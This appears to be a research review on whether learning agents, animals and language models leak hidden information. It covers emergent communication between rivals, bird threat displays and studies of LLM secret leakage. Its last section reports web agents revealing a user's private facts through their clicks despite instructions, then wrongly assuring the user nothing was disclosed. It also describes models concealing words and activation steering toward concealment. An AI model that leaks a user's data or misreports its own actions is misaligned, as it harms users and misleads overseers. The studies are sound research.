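Other researchers treat the trade-off between task and secrecy as a constraint. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets a minimum total reward and trains the agent to leave the observer as uncertain as possible about a secret. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) applies a similar idea to a moving vehicle, which must reach its target on time and stay close to a planned path without disclosing its intent. Experimenters could also lower the required reward to find out why a leak persists. If the leak shrinks each time they do, it persists because of the task. If it stays the same, the cause is more likely to be poor optimization or weak pressure to conceal.

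An agent may learn to hide information even if nobody rewards it for secrecy. In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025), an attacker plans a route to its goal using a private, simplified map, while a defender tries to infer the map and place barriers in the way. The attacker aims only to do well against the defender, but in simulations it conceals its map because this improves its performance.

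## Do learning agents send informative messages to their rivals?

An agent that has to move towards its goal reveals something by moving. It has more control over what it reveals through a message that only informs, because it can send the same message in every state without hindering its movement towards the goal. If such messages still carry information after long training, the sender may benefit from revealing it, the pressure to conceal it may have faded, or the training may have failed.

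Most early research on neural networks that learn to communicate gave both agents the same reward, and the few attempts with conflicting rewards had poor results. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the agents' rewards could conflict before communication failed.

### Two targets on a circle

In the game, the sender and receiver each have a target on a circle, and the receiver's target lies b degrees further round than the sender's. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 64, 128 or 256. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. When the bias b is 0 degrees, both agents want the same point. When b is 180 degrees, moving the point closer to one agent's target moves it equally far from the other's.

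If the messages carry no information, each agent loses 90 degrees on average. If the receiver could work out the sender's target exactly, it would add b to that target and lose nothing, while the sender would lose b. The two could also settle on a point halfway between their targets.

| Bias | Sender's loss if messages carry no information | If the receiver reads its target exactly | If they meet halfway |
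|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 90° | 30° | 15° |
| 60° | 90° | 60° | 30° |
| 90° | 90° | 90° | 45° |
| 120° | 90° | 120° | 60° |
| 150° | 90° | 150° | 75° |
| 180° | 90° | 180° | 90° |

Up to a bias of 90 degrees, the sender therefore loses nothing by sending informative messages, even to a receiver that interprets them perfectly. Above 90 degrees, the sender can still gain from a compromise, but it does better to reveal nothing than to let the receiver exploit it.

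Each agent was a small network with two hidden layers, and each pair played 480,000 rounds. The sender learned by policy gradient, with a bonus for varied behaviour. For each of seven biases, the researchers tried 100 combinations of learning rates, network sizes and other settings, with five random seeds each. They reported the combination with the lowest joint loss.

The lowest joint loss rose steadily with the bias, so the agents communicated less as their interests diverged. At 120 degrees the messages carried almost no information, and the amount was erratic. At 180 degrees they became uninformative after some early instability. This fits the theory for completely opposed interests, in which mutation makes signals meaningless. Here the bonus for varied behaviour acts as the mutation.

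Choosing the lowest joint loss favours settings in which the agents communicate, so the results at low bias show what learning can achieve rather than what it usually achieves. This also makes the failure at 120 degrees more convincing, because even the best of 100 settings achieved very little. At 180 degrees the criterion cannot favour any setting, because the two losses always add up to 180 degrees whatever the messages reveal. The losses also measure only the information the receiver uses, so a faint leak, or one whose meaning changed too quickly for the receiver to follow, would not show up in them.

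### Messages that stay informative without settling

Noukhovitch and colleagues present their results as an extension of Crawford and Sobel's theory of free messages, but the theory's predictions change on a circle. In the original game, each range of states that shares a message must be 4b longer than the range below it, where b is the bias. With a bias of 0.1, the two ranges were 0.3 and 0.7 long. On a circle the ranges cannot keep getting longer, because the last one borders the first. If the receiver always answers a given symbol with the same point, as this network did, its answer cannot depend on the message in any equilibrium with a bias above zero.

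The agents were therefore communicating at 30, 60 and 90 degrees without being at an equilibrium. Noukhovitch and colleagues report in a footnote that the agents' policies generally never converged, although their losses stayed low. A likely reason is that the sender gains by shifting its messages round the circle, which brings the receiver's answers closer to the sender's own target. The receiver learns to correct for the shift, and the sender shifts again. The meanings of the symbols keep changing, but a receiver that tracks these changes can still learn a lot from the messages.

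Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, analysed a cycle like this in Crawford and Sobel's original game. Their sender used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each message's payoff in each state and mostly sends the one with the highest estimate. Their receiver always knew the sender's current policy and responded optimally. They proved that if the sender explores little enough, learning has no chance of settling at any equilibrium once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states.

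In their simulations, with 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same message or messages for the highest states. In each lower state, it kept switching to the message for a higher state, to make the receiver overestimate. Eventually the sender used the lowest message only at random, so the receiver treated it as uninformative and answered with the overall average. That answer suited the sender in states near the middle, so it began using the message there, and the cycle continued.

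Over 1,000 runs, both agents did better on average than at the best equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel's bound applies only to equilibria, so agents that never reach one can do better, although Garrido-Merchán describes the bound as a limit that no architecture can exceed. The receiver in these simulations adapted instantly, but Calvano and colleagues expect messages to carry less information, perhaps none, if the receiver learns more slowly than the sender.

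Agents can also learn stable strategies. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had both sides learn at the same rate in a six-state version of the game, and reduced exploration towards zero. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Every run converged, and most ended at an equilibrium. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the mutual information between state and message matched that of either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Above 0.3, the only equilibrium is uninformative, and the agents typically learned it.

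Messages stayed informative in both studies, at a fixed level in one and in a language that kept changing in the other. But the senders had an incentive to inform, because a sender that does best when the answer is slightly above the truth still benefits if the answer rises when the truth does. The robots at the food had no such incentive, so senders that do worse when they are understood are a closer comparison.

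### When the receiver reads too much

Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried a version in which the sender transmitted a number instead of a symbol. The number was drawn at random from a bell curve whose mean and variance were set by the sender's network. The joint loss was lower than with symbols, but at biases of 120 and 150 degrees, the receiver took nearly all the benefit. It found its own target almost exactly, while the sender usually lost close to the full 120 or 150 degrees. The sender would have lost only 90 degrees by sending pure noise, and very few of the 100 settings gave it a better result than that.

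The researchers concluded that the receiver was reading the target "despite the sender's best efforts". They call this manipulation because they reserve the word "communication" for exchanges that benefit both sides.

The usual explanations for a lasting leak don't fit. The pressure to conceal had not faded, since at 150 degrees the leak was making the sender's loss about 60 degrees worse. The sender's task did not require an informative message. The agents were not at an equilibrium either, because the sender could easily have improved its result at once by switching to noise, but it did not learn to do so.

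An appendix to the paper supports this. When the network set the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance itself, the receiver exploited the sender much less often. With the logarithm, each step of learning multiplies the variance instead of adding to it, so a sender can go from precise to vague messages in fewer steps. Noukhovitch and colleagues suspect that optimization difficulties explain the original sender's poor performance. The leak was therefore a failure of learning, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would have persisted in the same form with a better learner.

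The improved sender still communicated, however. At 120 degrees the agents shared the loss fairly evenly, and at 120 and 150 degrees their joint loss was much lower than with the original sender. With symbols, the agents had communicated almost nothing at 120 degrees. The level of conflict at which communication fails therefore also depends on the type of message and the learning method.

### Agents that learned to say nothing

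Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, had pairs of agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent received its own values for the items but not the other's. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. In one version, they could not see each other's proposals and could exchange only strings of symbols with no built-in meaning.

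When each agent was rewarded only for its own share, most messages were one symbol repeated. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the agents' hidden values from the messages and the pool of items. It was right 21% of the time for the agent that moved first and 25% for the second agent, compared with 20% for a classifier that received no information. When the agents shared their rewards, it was right about the second agent's values 81% of the time.

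The 25% could be a slight leak of information or just noise. It is surprisingly low given that each agent produced its messages and proposals from the same internal layer, since that kind of sharing made messages informative by accident in the experiments of Lowe and colleagues. But the selfish agents proposed taking everything, whatever the items were worth to them. Their networks therefore had little need to represent the hidden values, so the shared layer held little information about them that could leak into the messages.

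Cao and colleagues thought that selfish agents might need repeated games to learn to communicate. Noukhovitch and colleagues reran the experiment and offered a different explanation. In their version, the agent that moved first took nearly everything when there was no communication, so communicating could only hurt it. They then replaced the symbols with a much simpler channel that let an agent show or hide each part of its proposal. The second agent showed parts of its proposals, while the first learned to hide everything.

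They also changed the rules so that a game ended only when one agent repeated the other's last proposal. Both agents then did badly without communication, but when given the symbols, they learned to use them and did better. The agents had therefore not communicated earlier because of their incentives, not because they were unable to.

This is the clearest case of a learning agent stopping an information leak that would have harmed it. The leak was also easy to stop, because the agent only had to leave three switches off.

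### When the rules decide the result

In three other studies, the set-up largely determined how much information the messages could carry.

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), uses a game in which a professor writes recommendation letters. A third of the students are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 for every student hired. If the professor could commit to a policy in advance, it would do best to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. A recommended student would then be strong 50% of the time, which is just enough for the employer to be willing to hire. The letters would carry 0.25 of a possible 0.92 bits of information about a student's quality.

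Without a binding promise, the professor gains by recommending everyone, and the employer then stops hiring. Ordinary policy-gradient agents learned this behavior, and the letters carried no information. Lin and colleagues obtained partly honest letters by penalizing the professor during training whenever the employer would do better to respond to a letter as if it were a different one.

In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the game required the professor to announce a policy and keep to it for 50 letters at a time. The professor learned to recommend all the strong students and 45% of the weak ones, or learned the same policy with the meanings of the two letters swapped. The same conflict thus produced either empty or partly honest messages, depending on whether the sender had to keep to its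 policy.

Sreenivas and Larson also ran a grid game in which a receiver that saw only about 10% of the grid collected apples with advice from a sender that could see all of it. In the most extreme condition, the sender lost a point for each apple collected, but the receiver still scored higher with the advice (−6.22) than alone (−20.81).

The sender had no way to stay silent, which weakens this result as evidence of a leak that survives complete conflict. At every step it had to recommend either the receiver's best move or its own. With advice, the receiver collected about 15 apples per episode, but its score was about 21 points lower than that. If the same 21 points were deducted when the receiver acted alone, it collected almost no apples. The sender would then have scored about −21 without advice, instead of −35. Even self-interested advice probably led the receiver around the grid and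 past apples that it would not otherwise have seen.

*Maynard Smith revisited* applied Q-learning to the Sir Philip Sidney game of begging, but within each condition the child was either always needy or never needy. No signal could therefore carry information about need, whatever the agents learned.

The child learned never to signal in 83.3%, 46.1% and 82.4% of runs under three sets of payoffs. These figures measure how often a learner drops a useless signal that reduces its reward, but not whether partly honest signals would appear if need varied, or how long they would last. The paper also argues that a child never gains by signalling, but it compares the child's payoffs while holding the parent's action fixed, and a signal is useful because it can change that action.

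### Does a plateau appear when messages are the only channel?

The amount of information in messages can level off well above zero if the sender gains when the receiver knows roughly what the state is. Condorelli and Furlan's agents reached such a level at an equilibrium, and those of Calvano and colleagues maintained one without ever settling. The amount usually fell almost to zero when the sender could only lose by being understood and had an easy way to reveal nothing. The exception was the sender that transmitted numbers, and changing how that sender learned largely stopped the receiver from exploiting it.

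These experiments cannot rule out a much lower plateau. Most of them measured information only at the end of training, or tracked the agents' losses instead. Cao and colleagues' classifier might also have missed a small leak.

We might still expect messages to leak less information than the robots' lights. Once a receiver ignores the messages, the sender earns the same reward whichever one it sends. Calvano and colleagues point out that a softmax learner sends equally rewarding messages with equal probability. If it does this in every state, its messages no longer depend on the state. Without this kind of exploration, nothing strengthens or weakens the link between state and message, so some of the old code could remain.

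Random behaviour had the opposite effect in the robots, because even lights that came on at random marked the crowd at the food.

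## Do animals in a contest reveal whether they will attack?

The learning agents in the last section communicated about facts fixed by the game, such as a target on a circle or the value of a pepper. An animal disputing a territory has its own next move to hide. It may attack or back down, and it can change its mind at any moment. Its rival would do better if it knew which to expect. This is the natural case closest to a hidden intention.

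### Why a fighter should keep its plans to itself

In the 1970s, Maynard Smith and others used game theory to argue that contestants should reveal nothing about what they will do next. In their best-known game, "hawks" always fight and "doves" always retreat from hawks. *Signaling Aggression* (van Staaden, Searcy and Hanlon, 2011) gives the payoffs, where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from an injury. A hawk that meets a dove gets V, two doves get an average of V/2 each, and two hawks get an average of (V − C)/2 each. If C is greater than V, the stable share of hawks is V/C. For example, if V is 2 and C is 10, one animal in five is a hawk.

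A contestant in this population would gain by knowing its opponent's plan. It should retreat from a hawk, getting 0 instead of −4, and fight a dove, getting 2 instead of 1. If hawks had a threat display that made doves retreat, a dove that copied it would win prizes without fighting, so copying would spread. Searcy and Nowicki (2005) explain in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* that once such cheating is common enough, receivers should evolve to ignore the display.

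Displays also carry no information if a contest resembles an auction, in which the animal willing to escalate furthest wins. Hurd (2010) points out in *Honest Signaling* that an animal that announces its limit allows its rival to go slightly beyond it. Every animal therefore hides its limit, whereas in the hawk–dove version every animal threatens as strongly as possible.

Some signs of fighting ability are hard to fake, whereas any bird can produce a threat that expresses only willingness to fight. A large toad, for example, croaks more deeply than a small one because of the physics of sound production. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) concluded that a difference between rivals, such as in size or weapons, should usually settle a contest without escalation, and that fights should break out when the rivals have imperfect information about the difference.

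Even signs of ability can mislead, and sometimes the sender doesn't know its own ability either. In the crayfish *Cherax dispar*, claw size is a poor guide to strength. *Self-deception in nonhuman animals* reports that males decided whether to escalate by comparing claw sizes. Males that were weak for their size escalated less often than others, but far more often than they should have if they had known their own strength. An animal's decisions reveal little about a hidden state that the animal itself barely knows.

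### Threat displays that rarely led to attack

Peter Caryl tested the theory in 1979 by reanalysing published data on the threat displays of birds. According to Hurd, Caryl found that few displays, if any, were followed by attack more than half the time. Different displays by the same species were about equally likely to be followed by attack, and a single display could predict retreat just as well as attack. These results seemed to confirm that animals hide their intentions. In the early 2000s, several reviewers objected that threat displays did consistently predict escalation, though weakly.

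A low rate of attack is ambiguous evidence of bluffing, because a threat that works drives the rival away and leaves the sender with nobody to attack. If a bird would have attacked any rival that stayed, its display was honest even when no attack followed. A fairer test needs a rival that does not leave.

### Manipulation and mind-reading

In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued more broadly that natural selection favours senders that manipulate receivers for their own benefit. They were replying to ethologists who, in their view, treated signalling as a cooperative exchange of information. They wrote, "If information is shared at all it is likely to be false information" (quoted in Searcy and Nowicki).

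The ethologist Robert Hinde called this argument a straw man, because ethologists had mostly studied animals torn between attacking and fleeing. Such an animal cannot predict its own next move, let alone inform others of it. Searcy and Nowicki object instead that receivers should stop responding to signals that are no use to them.

In a 1984 chapter, Krebs and Dawkins gave more weight to receivers and their "mind-reading", which meant predicting what another animal will do from the behaviour that usually comes first. For example, a dog has to draw back its lips before it bites, so a rival that notices the teeth can leave in time. Once rivals do so, a dog can drive them away by baring its teeth even when it does not intend to bite. Mind-reading thus turns a cue into a signal, and manipulation then makes the signal less reliable. In the resulting arms race, senders exaggerate and receivers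 develop what Hurd calls "sales resistance".

### How a threat can stay partly reliable

Magnus Enquist showed in 1985 that threats can be honest even if they take no effort to produce. In his model, each contestant knows whether it is strong or weak and chooses between two effortless signals. A weak animal that gives the "strong" signal scares off other weak animals, but a strong rival may attack it.

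A simplified version with invented numbers shows when bluffing pays. Let q be the share of strong animals, V the value of the prize, c what each weak animal loses in a fight with another weak one, and d what a bluffer loses when a strong rival attacks it. An honest weak animal retreats from strong rivals and gets V/2 − c, on average, against weak ones. A bluffer gets all of V from an honest weak rival, so bluffing pays when

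(1 − q)(V/2 + c) > q·d

If V is 4 and c is 1, a bluffer gains 3 each time it meets a weak animal. When a quarter of the population is strong, bluffing is worthwhile unless the bluffer loses more than 9 when attacked. When half the population is strong, any loss greater than 3 is enough to keep weak animals honest.

Searcy and Nowicki note that signals of intention can stay reliable if animals differ in how much they gain by winning. A male whose mate is fertile may have more reason than his neighbour to fight for his territory, and so to risk retaliation.

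In later models, some bluffing can persist in a mostly honest population, much like in the hybrid equilibria for begging. Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons modelled mantis shrimps. A newly moulted crustacean is a standard example of a bluffer because it waves a claw too soft to use. Hurd compares the receiver to someone in a city where 5% of $20 bills are counterfeit, so every bill buys $19 worth of goods. That person isn't really deceived, because the price already allows for the fakes. The New York Times (2006) reported that Rowell, Ellner and Reeve found a stable mixture of honesty and deception in a model with two receivers, one of them an eavesdropper.

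### Song sparrows facing a stuffed rival

Searcy, Anderson and Nowicki (2008), in *Is bird song a reliable signal of aggressive intent?*, recommend a test with a rival that can't leave. They had used it on wild male song sparrows. They played a brief recording of song in each male's territory, recorded his displays for five minutes, and then uncovered a stuffed song sparrow above the loudspeaker. Of 95 males, 20 attacked it within the 14 minutes allowed.

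The experimenters measured six displays that males give in disputes: how often a male switched between songs, how often he switched between variants of a song, how many songs he sang, how often he matched the song he had just heard, how often he waved his wings, and how many unusually quiet "soft songs" he gave. During the first five minutes, none differed significantly between males that later attacked and males that did not. Only the number of soft songs differed significantly between the minute before an attack and a matching minute for males that did not attack.

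Predictions based on soft song were correct for 74% of the 95 males, so they were wrong about roughly 25. Predicting "no attack" for every male would have been wrong about only 20. Because attacks were uncommon, soft song can still be informative despite producing more errors. Suppose that 14 of the 20 attackers and 19 of the other 75 males had sung softly. That would produce exactly 25 errors, but the chance of attack would be 42% after soft song and 10% without it. Most soft singers would not attack, yet a rival would still be wise to take this partly honest signal seriously.

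Soft song did better in other species. Ballentine, Searcy and Nowicki (2008), in *Reliable aggressive signalling in swamp sparrows*, used nearly the same design, and other researchers adapted it for black-throated blue warblers. Grieves, in a master's thesis at McMaster University, tested smooth-billed anis, which are group-living cuckoos, in Puerto Rico. The table compares the displays with a forecaster who always predicts no attack:

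| Species | Display | Trials | Attacks | Errors using the display | Errors if always predicting no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song sparrow | Soft song | 95 | 20 | About 25 | 20 |
| Swamp sparrow | Soft song and wing waves | 40 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Black-throated blue warbler | Soft song | 54 | 19 | 4 | 19 |
| Smooth-billed ani | "Hoot" call | 26 | 12 | 7 | 12 |

These figures somewhat overstate how useful the displays are to a rival, which has to decide while the contest is still going on. The sparrow results in the table come from the last minute before an attack, which the experimenters could identify only because they knew when the attack came. The warbler result uses displays from the whole trial. Swamp sparrows did give earlier warning, since 83% of the birds could be classified correctly from soft songs and calls known as rasps, recorded before the stuffed bird appeared.

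When hoots were used to predict attacks by anis, most of the errors were missed attacks. Birds hooted before six of the 12 attacks and in only one of the 14 trials without an attack. A hoot was therefore a strong warning, but six of the 19 trials without hoots also ended in an attack, so silence was only weak evidence that the bird would not attack. Hoots carried 0.18 bits of information about whether an attack would follow, out of a possible 1.00.

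The anis' other threat, throat inflation, was more revealing. A bird that was about to attack often craned its neck towards the rival and inflated its throat until the bare skin showed. In the 12 trials Grieves used to test this display, it came before all six attacks and never appeared otherwise. Across both types of trial, it preceded 11 of the 12 attacks, so it was probably not a perfect predictor. Grieves, Logue and Quinn (2015) compared 11 possible threat signals in birds by their mutual information with attack. Throat inflation ranked second among the visual signals, while hoots were below average.

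A stuffed bird neither responds nor retreats, so it could provoke attacks that a live rival would have avoided, or fail to draw out threats that depend on a rival's replies. The results therefore show which displays precede an attack on a rival that stays, but they don't measure how often animals bluff in ordinary disputes. Laidre, who studied the mandrills, and Sandra Vehrencamp suggested making the model more realistic.

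### Why most displays predicted so little

According to the 1970s argument, threats are uninformative because all contestants end up giving the same maximal display. The song sparrows did not fit this explanation because they still differed in how they sang, although most of the differences had little to do with which birds would attack.

van Staaden and colleagues describe two other explanations. One, from Malte Andersson, is that the displays used to predict attack, until bluffing spread and made them unreliable. If so, soft song may be a threat that bluffers have not yet eroded. The other is that many displays announce a smaller step than attack. In this view, a song sparrow first matches its rival's song, then sings softly, and only then attacks. Searcy, DuBois and colleagues (2013), in *A test of a hierarchical signalling model in song sparrows*, derive a prediction from this sequence,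 which is that matching should predict soft song strongly and attack only weakly.

Some evidence supports such a ladder of threats. Experimenters simulated an intruder that sang at the boundary of a male's territory and then moved to the centre. Males that kept matching the intruder's songs were more likely to go on to soft song and wing waving, and also to attack. The early test may have missed this because it did not include an intruder that escalated.

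### A leak, or a threat that pays?

Soft song is hard to explain as information that selection has failed to hide. Song sparrows apparently use it only in aggressive encounters, and it can be 36 decibels quieter than their loudest songs. A male could attack silently instead, just as half the anis that attacked did so without hooting. If soft song regularly harmed the males that used it, selection should have been able to remove it easily.

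Unlike the robots at the food, a male that is ready to fight may gain by revealing this, because his rival might leave. Both animals also benefit from avoiding injury. An animal that intends to back down more often has a reason to hide its intention than one that intends to fight.

Male European cuttlefish appear to reveal whether they will attack. Rivals display bold stripes, but the darkness of their faces varies. In encounters that ended without escalation, the male that withdrew always had the lighter face. When both faces stayed dark, the males usually began pushing and sometimes went on to grapple and bite. Males that had lost a contest and were then allowed to mate showed much darker faces when they met the same opponent again, and did not withdraw. Facial darkness therefore changed with the animal's motivation and did not depend only on its size. Cuttlefish are poor at telling the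 sexes apart, and researchers suggest that a light-faced male uses the stripes to identify himself as male while showing that he won't fight. A dark-faced bluffer could withdraw at the next stage with little penalty, so the penalty for bluffing may not be enough to explain why the signal is honest.

We lack good evidence on whether soft song helps the singer. When van Staaden and colleagues reviewed the subject, nobody had shown that it drives song sparrows away, partly because such tests are difficult to arrange in a defended territory. In corn crakes, soft calls predict attack and seem to make some rivals retreat. In one test, third parties intruded more often when the owner's simulated songs were soft than when they were loud, which is evidence against the proposal that quiet song helps the singer by hiding the dispute from other males. Singing quietly may instead make it clear which rival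 the threat is for. Soft song would be a signal that benefits the singer if playing it made rivals retreat, but a leak of the singer's intentions if it only helped them prepare for the attack.

The birds' movements are better evidence of a cue that the sender cannot hide. How close a song sparrow came to the loudspeaker predicted attack both in the first five minutes, when none of the six displays did, and in the final minute. A male can choose whether to sing softly, but he has to approach his rival to strike it.

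## Do language models reveal secrets they have been told to keep?

Selection has had many generations to act on what a song sparrow reveals before it attacks. A language model is a network trained first on text and then to follow instructions. A single message may contain both a secret and the instruction to keep it. If the model's answer gives the secret away, the model does not change, so it is just as likely to leak the next one.

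Telling a model to conceal something is therefore not the same as selecting for concealment. Earlier training in following instructions may have put some pressure on these models to conceal, but none of the studies below involved training a model to stop leaking. They measure a starting level of leakage, as Strouse and colleagues did with the Alice that was not penalized for showing its goal, and cannot show whether leakage would plateau under selection.

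### Agents that gave secrets away by clicking

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use a web browser on a user's behalf. In every session, the user's instructions included "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details." The agent first did a task on one website, where it came across a private fact about the user. It then did a task on another website, which offered options that matched particular values of that fact and a general option that revealed nothing.

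In one case, the agent looked up the user's role in a trade union and then registered the user for a community event. It could register the user through the union, through another organisation or as an individual. The event's website didn't request information about the union, but the agent's choice was visible to the site. Agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the matching option in 90.3% of sessions.

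The study used 20 scenarios, each with a different kind of secret, such as the user's occupation, subscription plan or bank, and five versions of the first job. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, ran the same browsing software for 9,760 sessions in total. About 2,000 of these were control sessions, in which the agent skipped the first website and so held no secret.

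Agents chose the general option in 87.2% of control sessions but in only 31.2% of sessions in which they held a secret. In 61.1% of sessions with a secret, they chose the specific option that matched it. They chose any given specific option in only 1.2% of sessions with a different secret, so a preference for particular options can't explain the result.

If a fact has four equally likely values and these average rates apply, a website that saw an agent pick a specific option could identify the true value about 94% of the time. On average, the agent's choice would carry about 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the value.

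In 18.1% of the sessions with a secret, the agent wrote in its notes, before reaching the second website, that it would not share what it had learned. This made little difference, as it still leaked the secret in 56.7% of those sessions, compared with 62.1% of the others.

In 34.5% of the leaking sessions, the agent then assured the user that it had disclosed nothing. One Claude agent opened the guide to the user's Premium plan and explained that it had used the plan's name only internally, to pick the right guide. The agent probably did not count clicking on the guide as disclosure, since an agent trying to cover up the leak would hardly have described how it happened.

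### Why did the agents choose the revealing option?

The agents' written reasoning supports this explanation. A GPT-5.6 agent that knew the user was a nurse decided to open a page of resources for clinicians "without sharing any other account or personal details." It applied the privacy instruction to what it might type and overlooked what its click would reveal. A Gemini agent reasoned that opening the guide to the user's plan would itself break the instruction, so it chose general help.

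Shahriar and colleagues found 840 sessions in which an agent had written the secret in its notes and then chose a general option. In 839 of them, its reasoning cited the privacy instruction. But the GPT-5.6 agent also recalled the instruction when it leaked the user's occupation, so recalling the instruction does not guarantee that an agent will keep the secret.

Some agents may also have leaked the secret because doing so helped them complete the job. The nurse's agent had to find the resources "most relevant" to the user, and the clinicians' page fitted that request better than the general one. The experimenters counted either page as completing the job, but an agent could reasonably see a conflict between helping the user and keeping the secret.

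Leakage depended heavily on the kind of secret. The researchers scored leakage as the percentage of sessions with a matching choice, minus the percentage in the control sessions. It averaged 83.0 points across ten scenarios about personal attributes, account settings and items linked to the user, but only 2.6 points when the secret was the user's bank and 2.8 when it was their health provider. The instruction mentioned "other accounts", so the agents may have followed its wording rather than its purpose. But most of the first jobs in these two scenarios didn't require the agent to use the secret, which also reduced leakage.

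Thirteen scenarios included some first jobs that required the secret and some that did not. In these scenarios, leakage averaged 70.7 points when the first job required the secret and 32.0 when it did not. Agents wrote the secret in their notes in 93.3% of sessions where the first job required it and 25.5% of sessions where it did not. Once the secret was in their notes, they leaked it at similar rates in both cases (81.3% and 84.8%). The notes may therefore matter because the agent rereads them at each step. Deleting the secret from some agents' notes would test this.

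### Hidden words and rivals who are listening

In the party game Chameleon, every player except one, the Chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the Chameleon is. If they catch the Chameleon, it can still win by guessing the word. A good clue shows the other players that the speaker knows the word without giving it away to the Chameleon.

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play a version of the game with a discussion before the vote. Small models gave the secret word away earlier and more often than large ones. Five of the ten models stated the word itself as their clue in at least some games, and the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, did so in every game. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but they named the word during the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games respectively, usually while explaining how the clues fitted it. In one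 game, the clues were "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and a player then said that they all pointed to rugby.

This mistake helped the Chameleon. When nobody had given the word as a clue, a caught Chameleon guessed it in 63% of games if someone named it in the discussion, and in 15% if nobody did. The prompt did not state that the Chameleon could read the discussion, although the rules listed the Chameleon among the participants. The stronger models could evidently give a clue without stating the word, but they failed to allow for the Chameleon reading the discussion.

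Success at keeping the word out of clues correlated strongly (0.85) with scores on a test of tracking what the people in a conversation know, but no higher than 0.51 with scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that keeping a secret depends on working out what others can infer, though the comparison included only ten models.

Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, reached a similar conclusion from a four-player version without discussion. GPT-5 players who knew the word won none of their 100 games against a GPT-5 Chameleon. They caught the Chameleon in 64 games, but it then guessed the word every time. They could have won 23% of games by giving clues unrelated to the word and always voting for the first player, because that catches the Chameleon a quarter of the time and leaves it a 1 in 16 chance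 of guessing the word.

Telling players to be cryptic had a limited effect. A caught Chameleon's success rate fell from 86% to 68% against players that used the model Llama 3.1 70B, and only from 71% to 68% against Qwen3 32B. Karabag and colleagues then found a pattern in each model's internal activity that corresponded to how revealing its clues were. Shifting the activity towards concealment lowered the success rates to 48% against Llama and 56% against Qwen, so the models could give vaguer clues than the instruction had produced. The researchers suggest that models misjudge how much others can work out. The adjusted Llama and Qwen players won only 11% and 18% of their games, respectively, so they still struck a poor balance between informing their allies and informing the Chameleon.

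In negotiations, keeping a secret can make it harder to reach a deal. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) had agents negotiate in groups while holding private information relevant to the agreement. GPT-5 at least partly revealed 35.1% of the private items. An explicit ban on disclosure, with penalties, lowered that share to 25.0%. The same ban lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's share from 56.0% to 50.7%.

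In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much a client loses when its negotiator reveals a secret. A scripted opponent that learned the worst terms a client would accept offered exactly those terms and would not improve them. When a simple rule-based negotiator revealed this limit in one sentence, it lost all the gains it would otherwise have made above the limit. Yet 17 language models revealed their client's limit in between 2% and 80% of negotiations. This hurt the client, but the loss did not train the model to behave differently next time.

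### Secrets that shape unrelated choices

A secret can also leak when the model has no reason to use it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word. The same model then read two stories and picked the one it thought had been written with a particular secret word. Five of the seven models were right 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In one story, a model whose word was "violin" described a slender stringed instrument in warm-coloured wood. The model had to choose its own subject, and the secret influenced that choice.

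A stricter instruction, to avoid anything associated with the word, made most models steer conspicuously away from its meaning. When the word was "patience", one model wrote about a man who smashed a plate and then drove off at over ninety. Readers of GPT-5.4's stories now chose correctly only 8.8% of the time, so reversing every answer would have been right 91% of the time. But the stricter instruction did hide the exact word. Given up to 20 guesses, readers named it in 2 of 210 trials, compared with 45 under the milder instruction.

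When Holtzman and West asked for short jokes instead, the secret did not leak at all. Several models told the same few stock jokes whatever the word was, which concealed it by accident.

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with numbers. They told eight models to keep a number private and gave them unrelated tasks, such as listing other numbers. The models tended to avoid the private number, which made it easier to infer. For two of the models, a program trained on the model's answers recovered every two-digit number in the test. With Claude Opus 4.6, the most emphatic instruction to protect the number produced the most avoidance and the most leakage.

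### Do larger models leak less?

The answer depends on the kind of leak:

| Study | Measure of the leak | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Games in which players gave the secret word as a clue | Qwen3-1.7B: 100% | GPT-5-mini: 0% |
| Holtzman and West | Stories matched to the right word (chance is 50%) | Gemma 3 4B: 59% | Gemma 3 27B: about 84% |
| Fairoze and colleagues | Information recovered about a two-digit number, out of 6.64 bits | GPT-5.4 nano: 0.02 bits | GPT-5.4: 3.55 bits |

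Larger models are better at not stating a secret, but the secret can have more influence on what else they write. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models take more account of their instructions and write more varied text, which gives the secret more choices to influence. A small model may keep a secret out of its stories only because the secret hardly affects what it writes.

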